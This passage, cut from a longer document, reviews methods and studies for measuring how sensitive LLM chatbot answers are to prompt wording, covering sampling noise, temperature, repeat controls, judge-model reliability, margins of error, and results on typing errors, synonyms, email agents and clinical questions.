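*T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. Suppose that after the words "Cooked rice keeps for", the token "four" scores 2, "ten" scores 0 and nothing else is plausible. The model writes "four" 88 percent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 98 percent of the time at 0.5. At zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token.

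Hosted models can answer the same prompt differently even at temperature zero, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives two reasons. Providers process many users' requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly alter the calculation. Successive requests may also go to different processors. These tiny changes can decide which of two tokens with nearly equal scores ranks first, and the rest of the answer may then differ. In Thinking Machines' own test, which tianpan.co describes in *temperature zero is not determinism* (2026), 1,000 identical requests to the model Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts. The first difference appeared around the 103rd token, so very short answers may be more stable.

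Providers also update their models without notice. If a tester sends the base messages on Monday and the variants on Friday, an update between those days could look like an effect of wording. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) reduced this risk by running the conditions it compared on the same day and fixing the model version where the provider allowed it. Sending base messages and variants in random order is even safer.

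### Sending the base message again

As a control, the tester sends the base message twice, in separate conversations, and scores the two answers the same way as answers to the base message and a real variant. If 12 percent of answers change when the message is reworded and 11 percent change when it is repeated exactly, there is little sign of a wording effect.

*Artificial Hivemind* (2025) controlled for sampling noise by also comparing responses to the same prompt. The researchers gave 42 models 30 open-ended requests, each worded five ways, and collected 20 responses to each version. The average similarity was 0.821 between responses to the same prompt and 0.781 between responses to different paraphrases. The distance from perfect similarity was therefore 0.179 without rewording and 0.219 with it, so about four fifths of the difference between responses to paraphrases also appeared when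 the wording stayed the same.

Testers have to treat reworded messages and repeats of the base message the same way. The most common of ten answers varies less than a single answer, so they should compare single runs with single runs. Lunardi and colleagues saw consistency fall with each added wording, but it would also fall with each added repeat if the model sampled its answers. A test with six wordings per question therefore needs a control with six copies of the base message.

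Even then, the difference between the two rates is only a rough guide. The chatbot in the earlier example answers "four days" to the formal rice question 90 percent of the time and to the casual one 70 percent of the time, and otherwise answers "ten days".

| Messages compared | Chance that two single answers differ |
|---|---|
| Formal and formal again | 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18% |
| Casual and casual again | 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% |
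| Formal and casual | 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 34% |

Rewording seems to add 16 percentage points of disagreement when the formal wording is the base, but to remove 8 points when the casual wording is the base. Testers can avoid this contradiction by repeating both wordings and averaging the two rates of disagreement between repeats, which gives 30 percent here. Subtracting that average from the rate of disagreement between the two wordings leaves 4 points.

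Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, a study of judge models, give a formula for what this difference measures. If *pₖ* and *qₖ* are the shares of answer *k* under the two wordings, the expected difference is

*½ Σ (pₖ − qₖ)²*,

which is ½(0.2² + 0.2²) = 0.04 in the example. It is zero only if the two wordings produce the same mix of answers. But squaring shrinks it, so it understates the practical effect, which is that 20 percent more of the casual users read "ten days".

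Noise can also hide an effect completely. Suppose the chatbot answers the base message with "four days" half the time and "ten days" half the time, but always answers the variant with "four days". The variant makes the answers consistent, yet they still differ from the base answers half the time, as often as two answers to the base message differ from each other. If repeats already disagree a lot, finding little extra disagreement between the base message and the variant is therefore weak evidence that the change had no effect. Bellibatlu and colleagues draw no conclusions from results where fewer than 90 percent of repeats agree.

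A more informative method is to collect many answers to each message and directly compare how often each answer appears. Li, Papay and Klinger (2025), in *Are Humans as Brittle as Large Language Models?*, collected 100 answers from each of five models for every combination of prompt and text. They measured the distance between two sets of answers with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. When the models rated how offensive a text was, a small change to a conjunction produced a divergence of 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the model, while reversing the order of the possible ratings produced one of 0.12 to 0.36.

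This method also needs a control, because two small samples from the same distribution will rarely match exactly. In the same study, groups of ten people also worked from different versions of the instructions. The groups' answers differed by 0.32 on average, compared with 0.22 for the models, probably in large part because ten answers is a small sample. Testers can find out how much distance to expect from chance by comparing two batches of answers to the unchanged base message.

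*Compared to What?* (2026) shows that a change can have a larger effect than sampling noise but no larger than harmless rewording, so fairness tests need the paraphrase baseline as well as repeats.

### Temperature zero or ordinary settings

Setting the temperature to zero removes most sampling noise and makes a test cheaper, since one run per message may be enough. However, the chatbot then gives only its most likely answer, which can exaggerate small differences or hide large ones. If a chatbot would normally say "four days" to 51 percent of formal users and 49 percent of casual users, and "ten days" to the rest, its answer at temperature zero would change with the wording, although users would hardly notice a difference in normal use. If the shares were 95 and 55 percent, the answer at temperature zero would stay the same, although in normal use 5 percent of formal users and 45 percent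 of casual users would be told "ten days".

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, shows that changing the temperature can also distort accuracy. Suppose a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between one third and certainty across the questions on a true-or-false test. With sampling, its average accuracy is 67 percent. At temperature zero, it correctly answers every question where that chance is above one half, which raises its accuracy to 75 percent. Miller advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

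The right temperature depends on the purpose of the test. A developer who wants to find out why one answer changed needs to reproduce it, and temperature zero helps. A claim about what users experience requires testing with the settings users have, with enough repeats to measure the noise. Testers can't always choose the temperature. According to *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), OpenAI's o-series and GPT-5 models do not support the setting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model accepts it but ignores it.

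### How rigid grading exaggerates sensitivity

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked in *Flaw or Artifact?* how much of the reported sensitivity to wording comes from the way researchers grade answers. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash) on six benchmarks, at temperature zero. They wrote 12 templates for each benchmark with GPT-4o's help. The templates kept the question the same but changed the instructions around it, and sometimes the option labels or the requested answer format.

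They then compared two ways of grading. The conventional way depended on the benchmark:

- On three multiple-choice tests, software checked which option the model considered most probable, without letting it write an answer.
- On NarrativeQA, which has questions about stories, software counted the words that the answer shared with the answer key. "Fifty years" got only half credit when the key said "50 years".
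- On MATH, software extracted the final answer and checked whether it was mathematically equivalent to the correct one.

In the other condition, a judge model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the response matched.

The difference was largest for Gemma 2 on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. With conventional grading, its accuracy ranged from 25 to 90 percent depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge model, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. The paper gives the remaining range as 17 points, but 12 values with that standard deviation can span at most about 2.5 points, so the correct figure is probably 1.7.

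Hua and colleagues also checked whether different templates ranked the models in the same order. A correlation of 1 means that they always did:

| Benchmark | Conventional grading | Judge model |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| SimpleQA | No conventional method | 0.81 |

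The multiple-choice rows cover only the four open models because the conventional method was not available for the others. Using a judge model made no difference on MATH, so software that recognises equivalent answers grades as well as a judge model, and the problem is crude matching.

The problem also affected Llama 2 7B, which is older than the models in the main test. Grading its answers with the judge model reduced the standard deviation across templates from 14.1 to 1.8 points and raised average accuracy from 37 to 56 percent. Earlier studies that used rigid grading may therefore have reported a good deal of sensitivity that did not exist.

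On the multiple-choice tests, however, the model writes an answer in one condition and only assigns probabilities to the options in the other, so we cannot credit all of the improvement to better matching. The written answers are still better evidence about chatbots, because users never see the probabilities.

Correctness varied more on individual questions than in these averages. Three students graded one model's answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. On 73 percent of the questions, all 12 answers got the same grade. The share ranged from 88 percent on SimpleQA to 52 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Hua and colleagues conclude that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but on the other 27 percent of questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. The model ran at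 temperature zero, so chance is unlikely to explain much of that variation. A single answer with a different grade puts a question in this group, so the share of affected answers is smaller than 27 percent.

### Judge models make mistakes too

In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how much judge models' verdicts depend on the wording of their instructions. They gave 25 models 880 items under two equivalent instructions, such as asking whether a statement is "factually correct" or whether it is "accurate". They also repeated the instructions unchanged to measure how often each model's verdict changed anyway.

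When judges rated the coherence of a summary from one to five, rewording reduced agreement by 18.1 percentage points more than repetition did. The difference was 5.7 points for judging whether a statement was true, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. Much of the difference on coherence came from the five-point scale, and it shrank to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and "low".

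These figures come from a rebuilt version of the benchmark. In the first version, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, the correct response always came first, so a judge that always picked the first response looked perfectly consistent. The new version includes no OpenAI models, and nobody independently checked that its paired instructions mean the same thing.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* found larger effects when five judge models applied five wordings of the same instructions. It measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is similar to Cohen's kappa but handles more than two sets of verdicts. Kappa was 0.89 when the instructions stayed the same. Across the different wordings, it averaged 0.69 for whether an answer was supported by evidence, 0.47 for whether it was correct, and 0.26 for the general quality of a dialogue. The dialogue question had a yes-or-no answer, so a short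 scale does not ensure consistent verdicts when the criterion is vague.

*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) tested how much a model's verdicts vary when its instructions stay the same. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini, acted as judges, comparing pairs of good answers to 29 tasks 50 times per pair. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the judge's most common verdict for that pair. The order of the two answers varied at random between runs, and GPT-4o mini favoured whichever came first, so part of this variation probably came from order rather than sampling noise. At temperature zero, the rates fell to 2.8 percent for GPT-4o mini and 7.9 percent for GPT-4.1 mini.

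In a smaller experiment, Yagubyan reworded the judges' instructions for ten of the tasks, and the most common verdict changed in 5 of 20 cases. The new instructions also asked for a step-by-step assessment, which changes the task as well as the wording. Because the answers in each pair were deliberately close in quality, many verdicts could have favored either answer.

These studies do not overturn the findings of *Flaw or Artifact?*, because they measure something else. In a wording test, the judge's instructions stay the same while the answers vary, so the judge needs to give equal grades to equivalent answers in different styles. JudgeSense does not test this, because it never rewords the text being judged. The best evidence is the comparison with the students' grades, where Hua and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.92 overall but only 0.67 on NarrativeQA, which has some of the freest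 answers. The case for judge models is therefore strongest for short answers with a known correct answer, and weaker for paragraphs of advice.

The repeat control also accounts for random grading errors, provided that the same judge model grades the repeats with the same instructions, because such errors will affect repeats and variants alike. Errors that depend on style can still distort the comparison. If casual messages get replies like "4 days tops" and the judge misgrades such phrases, the errors will affect the variants but not the repeats. People therefore need to check a sample of pairs that the judge marked as different and a sample that it marked as the same, without knowing which wording produced each answer.

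A judge can make grading errors even when its repeated verdicts closely agree. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) points out that high agreement applies only to that one judge with that one set of instructions. Testers can learn more by regrading part of the data with a second judge and with reworded instructions. If the difference between variants and repeats stays about the same, it probably does not come from the grading.

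### Counting questions, not answers

A tester who writes ten variants of each of 200 questions has 2,000 comparisons, but they are not independent. If a question about how long rice keeps is hard for the chatbot, several of its variants will probably change the answer, whereas all ten variants of an easy question may get the same answer. Treating the comparisons as independent makes the result look more precise than it is.

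*GYROval* (2026) cites a formula from survey research for the size of this error. If each question has *n* variants and *ρ* is the correlation between results for the same question, the variance is larger than for independent data by a factor of

*1 + ρ(n − 1)*.

With ten variants and a correlation of 0.5, the factor is 5.5, so the 2,000 comparisons are worth about 364 independent ones. For a flip rate of 10 percent, these are the approximate 95 percent margins of error:

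| Questions | Variants per question | Margin of error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1 | ±1.3 |
| 1,000 | 2 | ±1.6 |
| 400 | 5 | ±2.3 |
| 200 | 10 | ±3.1 |
| 100 | 20 | ±4.3 |

Each added question takes extra messages because it needs its own base answer and repeat. But for a fixed total number of messages, testing more questions with fewer variants often gives a smaller margin of error. Testing 200 questions with ten variants, a base message and one repeat each takes 2,400 messages. With one variant per question instead of ten, the same total covers 800 questions and reduces the margin from ±3.1 points to ±2.1.

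The simplest correct analysis uses one number per question. If *sᵢ* is the flip rate for question *i*, *s̄* is the average of these rates and *N* is the number of questions, the standard error is

*√( Σ (sᵢ − s̄)² / (N(N − 1)) )*,

and the 95 percent margin of error is 1.96 times that. To compare variants with repeats, testers can let *sᵢ* be the difference between the two rates on question *i*. This usually gives a smaller margin than two separate estimates, because questions on which the chatbot is unsure tend to raise both rates. Miller recommends the same approach for comparing two models. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one.

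For scores whose margin of error has no simple formula, such as the spread between wordings, testers can use a bootstrap. They draw 200 questions at random from their 200, allowing repeats, and keep all the answers to each one. They recalculate the score, repeat the process a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the results. *evalci* (2026) describes a software library that draws whole groups of related answers in this way and can also correct for multiple comparisons. That correction matters in a test of nine styles because one may stand out by luck.

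These methods don't make a very small test reliable. *GYROval* cites a minimum of about 50 groups for standard errors of this kind, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual formulas with fewer than a few hundred data points and recommends Bayesian models instead. A group may also span several questions. The 250 relevance items in JudgeSense come from only 50 topics, and its 25 judges come from eight developers. When Bellibatlu and colleagues allowed for similarities between judges from the same developer, their standard errors grew by a factor of about 1.4 to 1.6. Only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy then clearly exceeded 2 points, the smallest loss they considered important.

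Adding questions to a test cannot correct an error that affects all of them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated how much each part of a test contributes to the uncertainty of its average score. On MMLU, differences between questions accounted for about 80 percent of the uncertainty and prompt wording for 2.7 percent, so it was best to add more wordings only after running out of questions. On a safety benchmark without an answer key, the choice of judge model accounted for 44 percent. Using three judges and three prompts on that benchmark, instead of one of each, would cut the standard error by about half at nine times the cost.

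Messing was estimating average scores, and one wording per question can be enough for that. A wording test needs at least one variant of each question, and more to estimate a worst-case score. Claims about a whole style also need variants from more than one writer. If one language model wrote all the casual variants, 2,000 questions will give a precise estimate of how the chatbot reacts to that model's casual English, but not to casual English in general.

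## How much current chatbots' answers depend on wording

Rewording a question usually lowers recent chatbots' accuracy by a few percentage points, and sometimes doesn't lower it at all. Typing errors can lower it by ten points or more, and so can hints and formal phrasing when the chatbot has to carry out a task. Many published drops are partly due to sampling noise or to edits that changed the meaning, so the true effect of wording is often smaller.

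### Typing errors

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tested GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off and with reasoning set to high. They used 100 questions from each of four benchmarks: yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ), everyday physical problems (PIQA), choosing the likeliest continuation of a text (HellaSwag) and school mathematics (GSM8K). In 10 percent of the words, a program either replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard or swapped two adjacent letters. For the smaller open models, the researchers used 1,000 questions per benchmark. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers:

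| Model | Original | Neighbouring key | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6 | 55.0 | 53.9 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile. The averages support this, but the effect varies by benchmark. With neighbouring-key errors, reasoning increased the drop in score on HellaSwag from 6 to 23 points but reduced it on PIQA from 16 to 8. A score of 75 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about 8 points, so only a larger test could show whether the conclusion is right.

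Some of the edits also changed the question, because the program could alter digits. A model could solve the altered problem correctly and still get no credit. Zhu and colleagues looked at mathematics problems that four open models had solved in the original wording. With swapped letters, the models failed 77 percent of the problems in which an error affected a number and 33 percent of the others, and the second figure is the better evidence of poor robustness.

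Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5 and six open models on six multiple-choice benchmarks. They protected mathematical expressions from typing errors, and a judge model found that 99.8 percent of a sample of the riskiest edits kept the information needed to answer. They sorted the changes into four groups:

- Word-level errors: typing errors, extra spaces, missing function words, and words split or run together.
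- Stray characters: spaces, quotation marks or line breaks before and after the question.
- Added text: for example a persona or an emotional phrase.
- Paraphrases: rewordings written by GPT-4o.

For each group, the table gives the drop in percentage points from the original score to the score under the most harmful change, averaged over the benchmarks:

| Model | Word-level errors | Stray characters | Added text | Paraphrases |
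|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures overstate the typical effect because they reflect only the worst change in each group. In a separate test of Opus 4.5, three of the most harmful word-level errors lowered its score by 2.8 points on average. Typing errors alone lowered its MMLU score by about 2 points, even though every word had a 50 percent chance of containing one. Romanou and colleagues also ran each test only once. The lowest of several noisy scores will usually fall below the original score even if the changes have no effect, so chance accounts for part of the drops.

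The results for GPT-5 come from its minimal reasoning setting, and the model may do better when it reasons for longer. But longer reasoning does not reliably solve the problem. When Opus 4.5 reasoned step by step, its average loss fell only from 2.8 to 2.4 points.

Romanou and colleagues also calculate a brittleness score, which is the share of the variation in correctness that occurs between wordings of the same question. If *pᵢ* is the share of wordings in which a model gets question *i* right, *p̄* is its average accuracy and *N* is the number of questions, the score is

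*(Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / N) / (p̄(1 − p̄))*.

In the earlier example of twenty answers, the chatbot got the rice question right in every wording, the lobster question in 80 percent, the Australia question in 60 percent and the planet question in none. The numerator of the score is (0 + 0.16 + 0.24 + 0) / 4 = 0.10 and the denominator is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the score is 42 percent. Most of the open models scored around 50 percent, and the two commercial models scored above 25 percent.

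A model can get a high brittleness score even if its answers vary very little. A model that answers each question correctly in 99 percent of wordings would have a brittleness score of 100 percent, because its few errors are the only variation. The score is therefore a poor way to compare a strong model with a weak one.

### Synonyms, sentence structure and model rankings

In the study that turned "Hierarchy of needs" into "Ladder of necessities", synonyms lowered MMLU scores much more than changes to sentence structure did. This was also true of the newer models. GPT-5 mini lost 9.3 points with synonyms and 1.8 with new sentence structures, and Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 8.8 and 2.1.

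Kostić and colleagues also used AMEGA, the benchmark that most resembles a chat, and there the gap almost disappears. AMEGA has 135 open questions about clinical cases, and a judge model awards up to 50 points per case. Substituting synonyms lowered the average score by 1.25 points, and changing the sentence structure lowered it by 0.54. A free-text answer can miss one detail and still earn credit for the rest, whereas a multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

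Kostić and colleagues also compared how the 23 models ranked before and after the changes. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and falls as more pairs of models change places:

| Benchmark | Tau after synonym changes | Tau after structure changes |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| SQuAD | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| AMEGA | 0.89 | 0.87 |

These correlations are high, even though the paper calls leaderboards brittle. The rankings shifted most where many models had nearly equal scores. On SQuAD, for example, GPT-4.1 Nano dropped from 8th to 12th place after the synonym changes.

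Romanou and colleagues found that a single change altered the ranking of their six open models in 63 percent of cases. They count any change in ranking, including two nearly tied models trading places. Both results suggest that rewording can decide which of two similar models ranks higher, but rarely puts a weak model above a much stronger one.

Larger models lost more accuracy than smaller ones when synonyms replaced words on MMLU, with a correlation of 0.84 between size and loss. Much of this is because the smallest models had little accuracy to lose. Llama 3.2 1B got 25.7 percent of the original questions right, and guessing gives 25 percent. Size made little difference among capable models, with Qwen3 4B losing 9.7 points and the Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters losing 9.4. On SQuAD and AMEGA, larger models tended to lose less.

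### Questions of fact and questions of opinion

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared factual questions with questions about beliefs and values, such as those in the World Values Survey. They tested open models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families on three datasets of each type, at temperature zero. Their score is agreement with the most common answer, calculated separately for each kind of change:

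| Change | Factual questions | Belief questions |
|---|---|---|
| Synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Logically equivalent instruction | 0.943 | 0.928 |
| Spelling errors | 0.938 | 0.917 |
| Paraphrase | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Different option labels | 0.827 | 0.771 |
| Different layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Different order of options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

Answers to belief questions were less stable, but most of the gap came from layout and the order of the options, which chatbot users rarely supply. Paraphrases produced a gap of 5 percentage points, and synonyms produced a gap of half a point.

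Kamal and colleagues describe synonyms as comparatively harmless, while Kostić and colleagues found them damaging, but their results differ less than their conclusions. In the first study, an agreement of 0.938 means that about 6 percent of answers differed from the most common one. In the second, a 7.7-point drop in accuracy means that at least 7.7 percent of answers changed. Kamal and colleagues were comparing synonyms with the order of options, which had a much larger effect, while Kostić and colleagues were comparing them with sentence structure.

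The figures for the order of options are hard to believe. The most common answer to a question is at least as frequent as the correct one, so an agreement of 0.485 means the models got at most 48.5 percent of the reordered factual questions right. In the study by Kostić and colleagues, even Llama and Mistral models with 8 billion parameters scored about 62 percent on MMLU. One possible explanation is that the scoring sometimes compared the letters of the chosen options instead of their contents.

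*Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models can stand in for survey respondents, found much smaller order effects in most models. Reversing the order of the options in a question about interest in politics changed the share choosing a given answer by about half a percentage point or less for three models, 10.6 points for a Mistral model, and 4.4 points for people.

The same benchmark found that models can be more consistent than people on value questions. People gave the same answer to different paraphrases about 85 percent of the time. One model, Scout, did so about 90 percent of the time, and the other eight always did. This is a good result for a test of wording robustness, though it would be a fault in a simulated survey, because real respondents vary. It also doesn't show that the models would maintain the same opinion in a longer conversation.

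### Email assistants

A chatbot that manages someone's email can do harm by acting wrongly or by leaving something undone. Chen, Dutt and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Request*, tested GPT-5.6 Terra, the newest model in any of the studies that compare kinds of wording, although OpenAI has since released newer ones. They used three benchmarks:

- EnronQA: 400 questions that the system answers by searching a person's emails.
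- ToolTalk: 50 conversations in which an agent has to use software tools. A conversation counts as a success only if the agent makes every required call and takes no wrong action.
- WorkBench: 90 email tasks, which count as done only if they leave the mailbox and other data in exactly the right state.

A language model rewrote each request in ten styles, and a judge model checked that it still asked for the same thing. Four of the styles (direct, concise, calm and grammatical) were plain rewrites, which serve as a paraphrase baseline. The table gives the scores for the original requests and the changes in percentage points:

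| Request | EnronQA | ToolTalk | WorkBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.8 | 52.7 | 90.7 |
| Plain rewrites, average of four | −0.1 | −3.6 | −0.8 |
| Indirect | −3.2 | −22.4 | −10.7 |
| Formal | −1.0 | −13.9 | −12.2 |
| Casual | −1.0 | −4.0 | −0.4 |
| Wordy | −3.0 | −4.7 | −1.9 |
| Emotional | +0.5 | −8.7 | −8.5 |
| Ungrammatical | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |

Chen and colleagues made 42 comparisons, including those for four dialects, which also lowered some scores. They did not correct for the number of comparisons, and about two would look significant by chance even if wording had no effect. Chance is unlikely to explain the large losses from indirect and formal requests on ToolTalk, but the smaller effects are less certain.

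Another objection to the result for indirect requests is that an agent that does nothing may be cautious rather than confused. If told "Tuesday's meeting isn't happening any more" instead of "Delete Tuesday's meeting", a careful human assistant might ask before deleting anything. Formal requests don't have this problem, because "Please delete the meeting scheduled for Tuesday" is as clear as the original. The drop of 12 to 14 points for formal requests is therefore more worrying.

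The agents mostly failed by leaving out required actions. Across three models, the share of required tool calls that the agents made fell by 7 to 17 percentage points when requests were indirect or formal. The rate of wrong actions did not change significantly in any of the six comparisons. An omission is usually less harmful than a wrong action, such as deleting the wrong email, but it is easier to miss, especially when the agent's reply sounds as if everything went well.

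On EnronQA, the researchers could measure whether the search found the right email separately from whether the answer was correct. With BM25, a search method that matches words, wordy requests reduced accuracy by 26 points. The right email was among the top five results 28 points less often, so the search accounts for essentially all of the loss. When BM25 had found the right email for the original request, it found it again for 95.7 percent of the rewrites with the least padding but only 44.6 percent of those with the most.

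With SPLADE, a search method that learns which words matter, wordy requests barely affected the search and lowered accuracy by only 3 points. A tester who saw only the final answers might have blamed the language model for a fault in the search. Indirect requests, however, lowered accuracy with SPLADE by 3.2 points but the search's success rate by only 1.8, so some of the errors arose after the system had found the right email.

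### Clinical questions

Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on 200 multiple-choice medical questions and 1,761 clinician-checked rewordings of them. Depending on the model and the dataset, 7 to 17 percent of rewordings changed the answer. On 15 to 37 percent of questions, at least one rewording changed whether the answer was right.

The second range is higher because each question had up to ten rewordings, and one bad result was enough to count the question. Weak models can also get low figures by being wrong on every wording. Qwen2.5 1.5B had the lowest figure, 15 percent, but got only 29 percent of those questions right. A biomedical version of Qwen3 8B had the highest figure and was also the most accurate model on the same dataset, with 72 percent right.

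Turning the question around and translating clinical terms into everyday language changed the most answers. Expanding abbreviations and switching between active and passive voice changed fewer. Everyday terms can be less precise, so some answers may have changed because the translation lost information that the checks missed. Medical training did not reliably make the models more stable.

Alkaeed and colleagues compressed models by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16, which saves memory, and found that this sometimes made the models' answers less stable. On one dataset, compressing Llama 3.1 8B raised the share of rewordings that changed its answer from 3 to 7 percent. The share of questions where rewording changed whether the model answered correctly rose from 12 to 20 percent. Testers should test the compressed version if that is the one people will use.

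Alkaeed's separate study of older models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, is weaker evidence. With 100 samples per condition, GPT-3.5's rate of valid responses fell from 99 percent to 96 percent when the words changed and to 94 percent when the sentence structure changed. These drops are too small to support the paper's claim that models "often break down" when the sentence structure changes.

Clinicians would not rely on a model with 1.5 billion parameters for a diagnosis, and the results may not apply to the large models behind commercial chatbots. But the results show that many patients' cases can be affected even when the flip rate is low.

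### Proposed causes

Zhu and colleagues argue that typing errors reduce accuracy mainly because they change how software splits text into tokens. A common word such as "refrigerator" may be a single token, while the misspelling "refrigirator" may become several fragments that rarely occur together. They rule out added length as the cause because inserting "um" and "you know" also lengthens a message but hardly affected accuracy, even at the highest rate they tested.

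The direct evidence for splitting as the explanation is mixed. Among 4,160 examples that open models had answered correctly before the edits, the models were more likely to get those with more fragmented text wrong afterwards. But the sample combined lightly and heavily misspelled texts, and heavily misspelled texts are both more fragmented and harder to read for other reasons. In a controlled test on 500 mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B scored 66.2 percent with harmless padding, 64.2 percent with neighbouring-key errors and 68.2 percent with swapped letters. If splitting were the whole explanation, the model should have scored lower with both kinds of error than with the padding.

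The size of the effect also varies between the paper's experiments. With the same model and benchmark, neighbouring-key errors in 10 percent of the words lowered the score by 5 points in the controlled test, 18 in the main test and 38 in a test on 100 problems. Until someone explains these differences, the controlled test is a weak basis for a conclusion about causes.

A second explanation is that models do worse on text that was rare in their training data. Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this idea for fragments. They gave 100 mathematics problems containing the kinds of mistakes that scanning software makes to Llama 3.3 70B. These mistakes split the words into more fragments than swapped letters did, but accuracy fell only from 95 to 91 percent, while with swapped letters it fell to 79 percent. They attribute this to the model having seen such fragments before, but they did not measure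 how often the fragments occurred in the training data. Swapped letters may also have lowered accuracy more because they can turn one valid number into another.

Rarity could also explain the effects of synonyms, formality and hints, which splitting cannot easily explain because they usually consist of common words. Kostić and colleagues suggest that high-scoring models may have adapted too closely to a benchmark's own language. If a model saw MMLU questions in training, the original wording has an unfair advantage and any rewording will look harmful. The near-zero effect of GPT-4o's paraphrases on several models fits the idea that familiar phrasing helps, because language models tend to write in standard phrases. But none of these studies counted how often a phrasing appeared in training data, so the evidence is indirect. In the earlier dialect test, dialect also did more harm than typing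 errors that were equally hard for a model to predict, so unfamiliarity is unlikely to be the only cause.

The third explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a model gives some tokens more weight than others. Zhu and colleagues found that, in open models, misspelled words often received a larger share of the attention than their share of the text. They suggest that this draws attention away from the information the model needs.

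Misspellings do shift the models' attention, but that shift alone does not explain the lost accuracy. Llama 3.1 8B attended less to misspelled words in mathematics problems than in yes-or-no questions, yet its accuracy fell several times as much on the mathematics. Reducing the attention to unusual tokens made the results worse by up to 31 points. Another experiment gave the models the attention pattern from the correctly spelled text but left the misspelled tokens in place. Accuracy fell further in all four models, significantly in three. Restoring both the attention and the original tokens recovered 45 to 71 percent of the loss in three of the models. The models apparently use the fragments of a misspelled word to work out the intended word.

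Which part of a message contains the errors matters more than how much attention the model gives them. Accuracy fell by 21 points when swapped letters affected the relevant part of a mathematics problem, but by only 2.5 when they affected an irrelevant sentence of equal length. This is the best-supported finding about causes. A simple interpretation is that a misspelled detail does harm when the model cannot recover it from the rest of the message. It is unknown whether the same holds for GPT-5.4, because outsiders cannot inspect its attention.

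### Differences between models and differences in scoring

Llama 3.1 8B took part in four of these studies. Its results show how much the answer depends on the test when the model stays the same:

| Study | Change | Result for Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Typing errors in 10 percent of words | Accuracy down 15 to 16 points |
| Romanou and colleagues | Most harmful word-level error | Accuracy down 9.4 points |
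| Romanou and colleagues | Most harmful stray characters | Accuracy down 21.6 points |
| Romanou and colleagues | Most harmful paraphrase | No change in accuracy |
| Kostić and colleagues | Synonyms, MMLU | Accuracy down 8.1 points |
| Kostić and colleagues | Sentence structure, MMLU | Accuracy down 2.3 points |
| Alkaeed and colleagues | Clinical rewordings | 7 to 12 percent of answers changed |
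| Alkaeed and colleagues | Clinical rewordings | Correctness changed on 20 to 26 percent of questions |

The last two rows describe the same answers and differ only in how they were scored. Scoring may also explain why paraphrases seem harmless in one study while clinical rewordings change up to 12 percent of answers in another. Accuracy can stay the same if as many answers become right as become wrong, but a flip rate counts both kinds of change. Most of the other differences in the table arise because the studies used different edits and questions.

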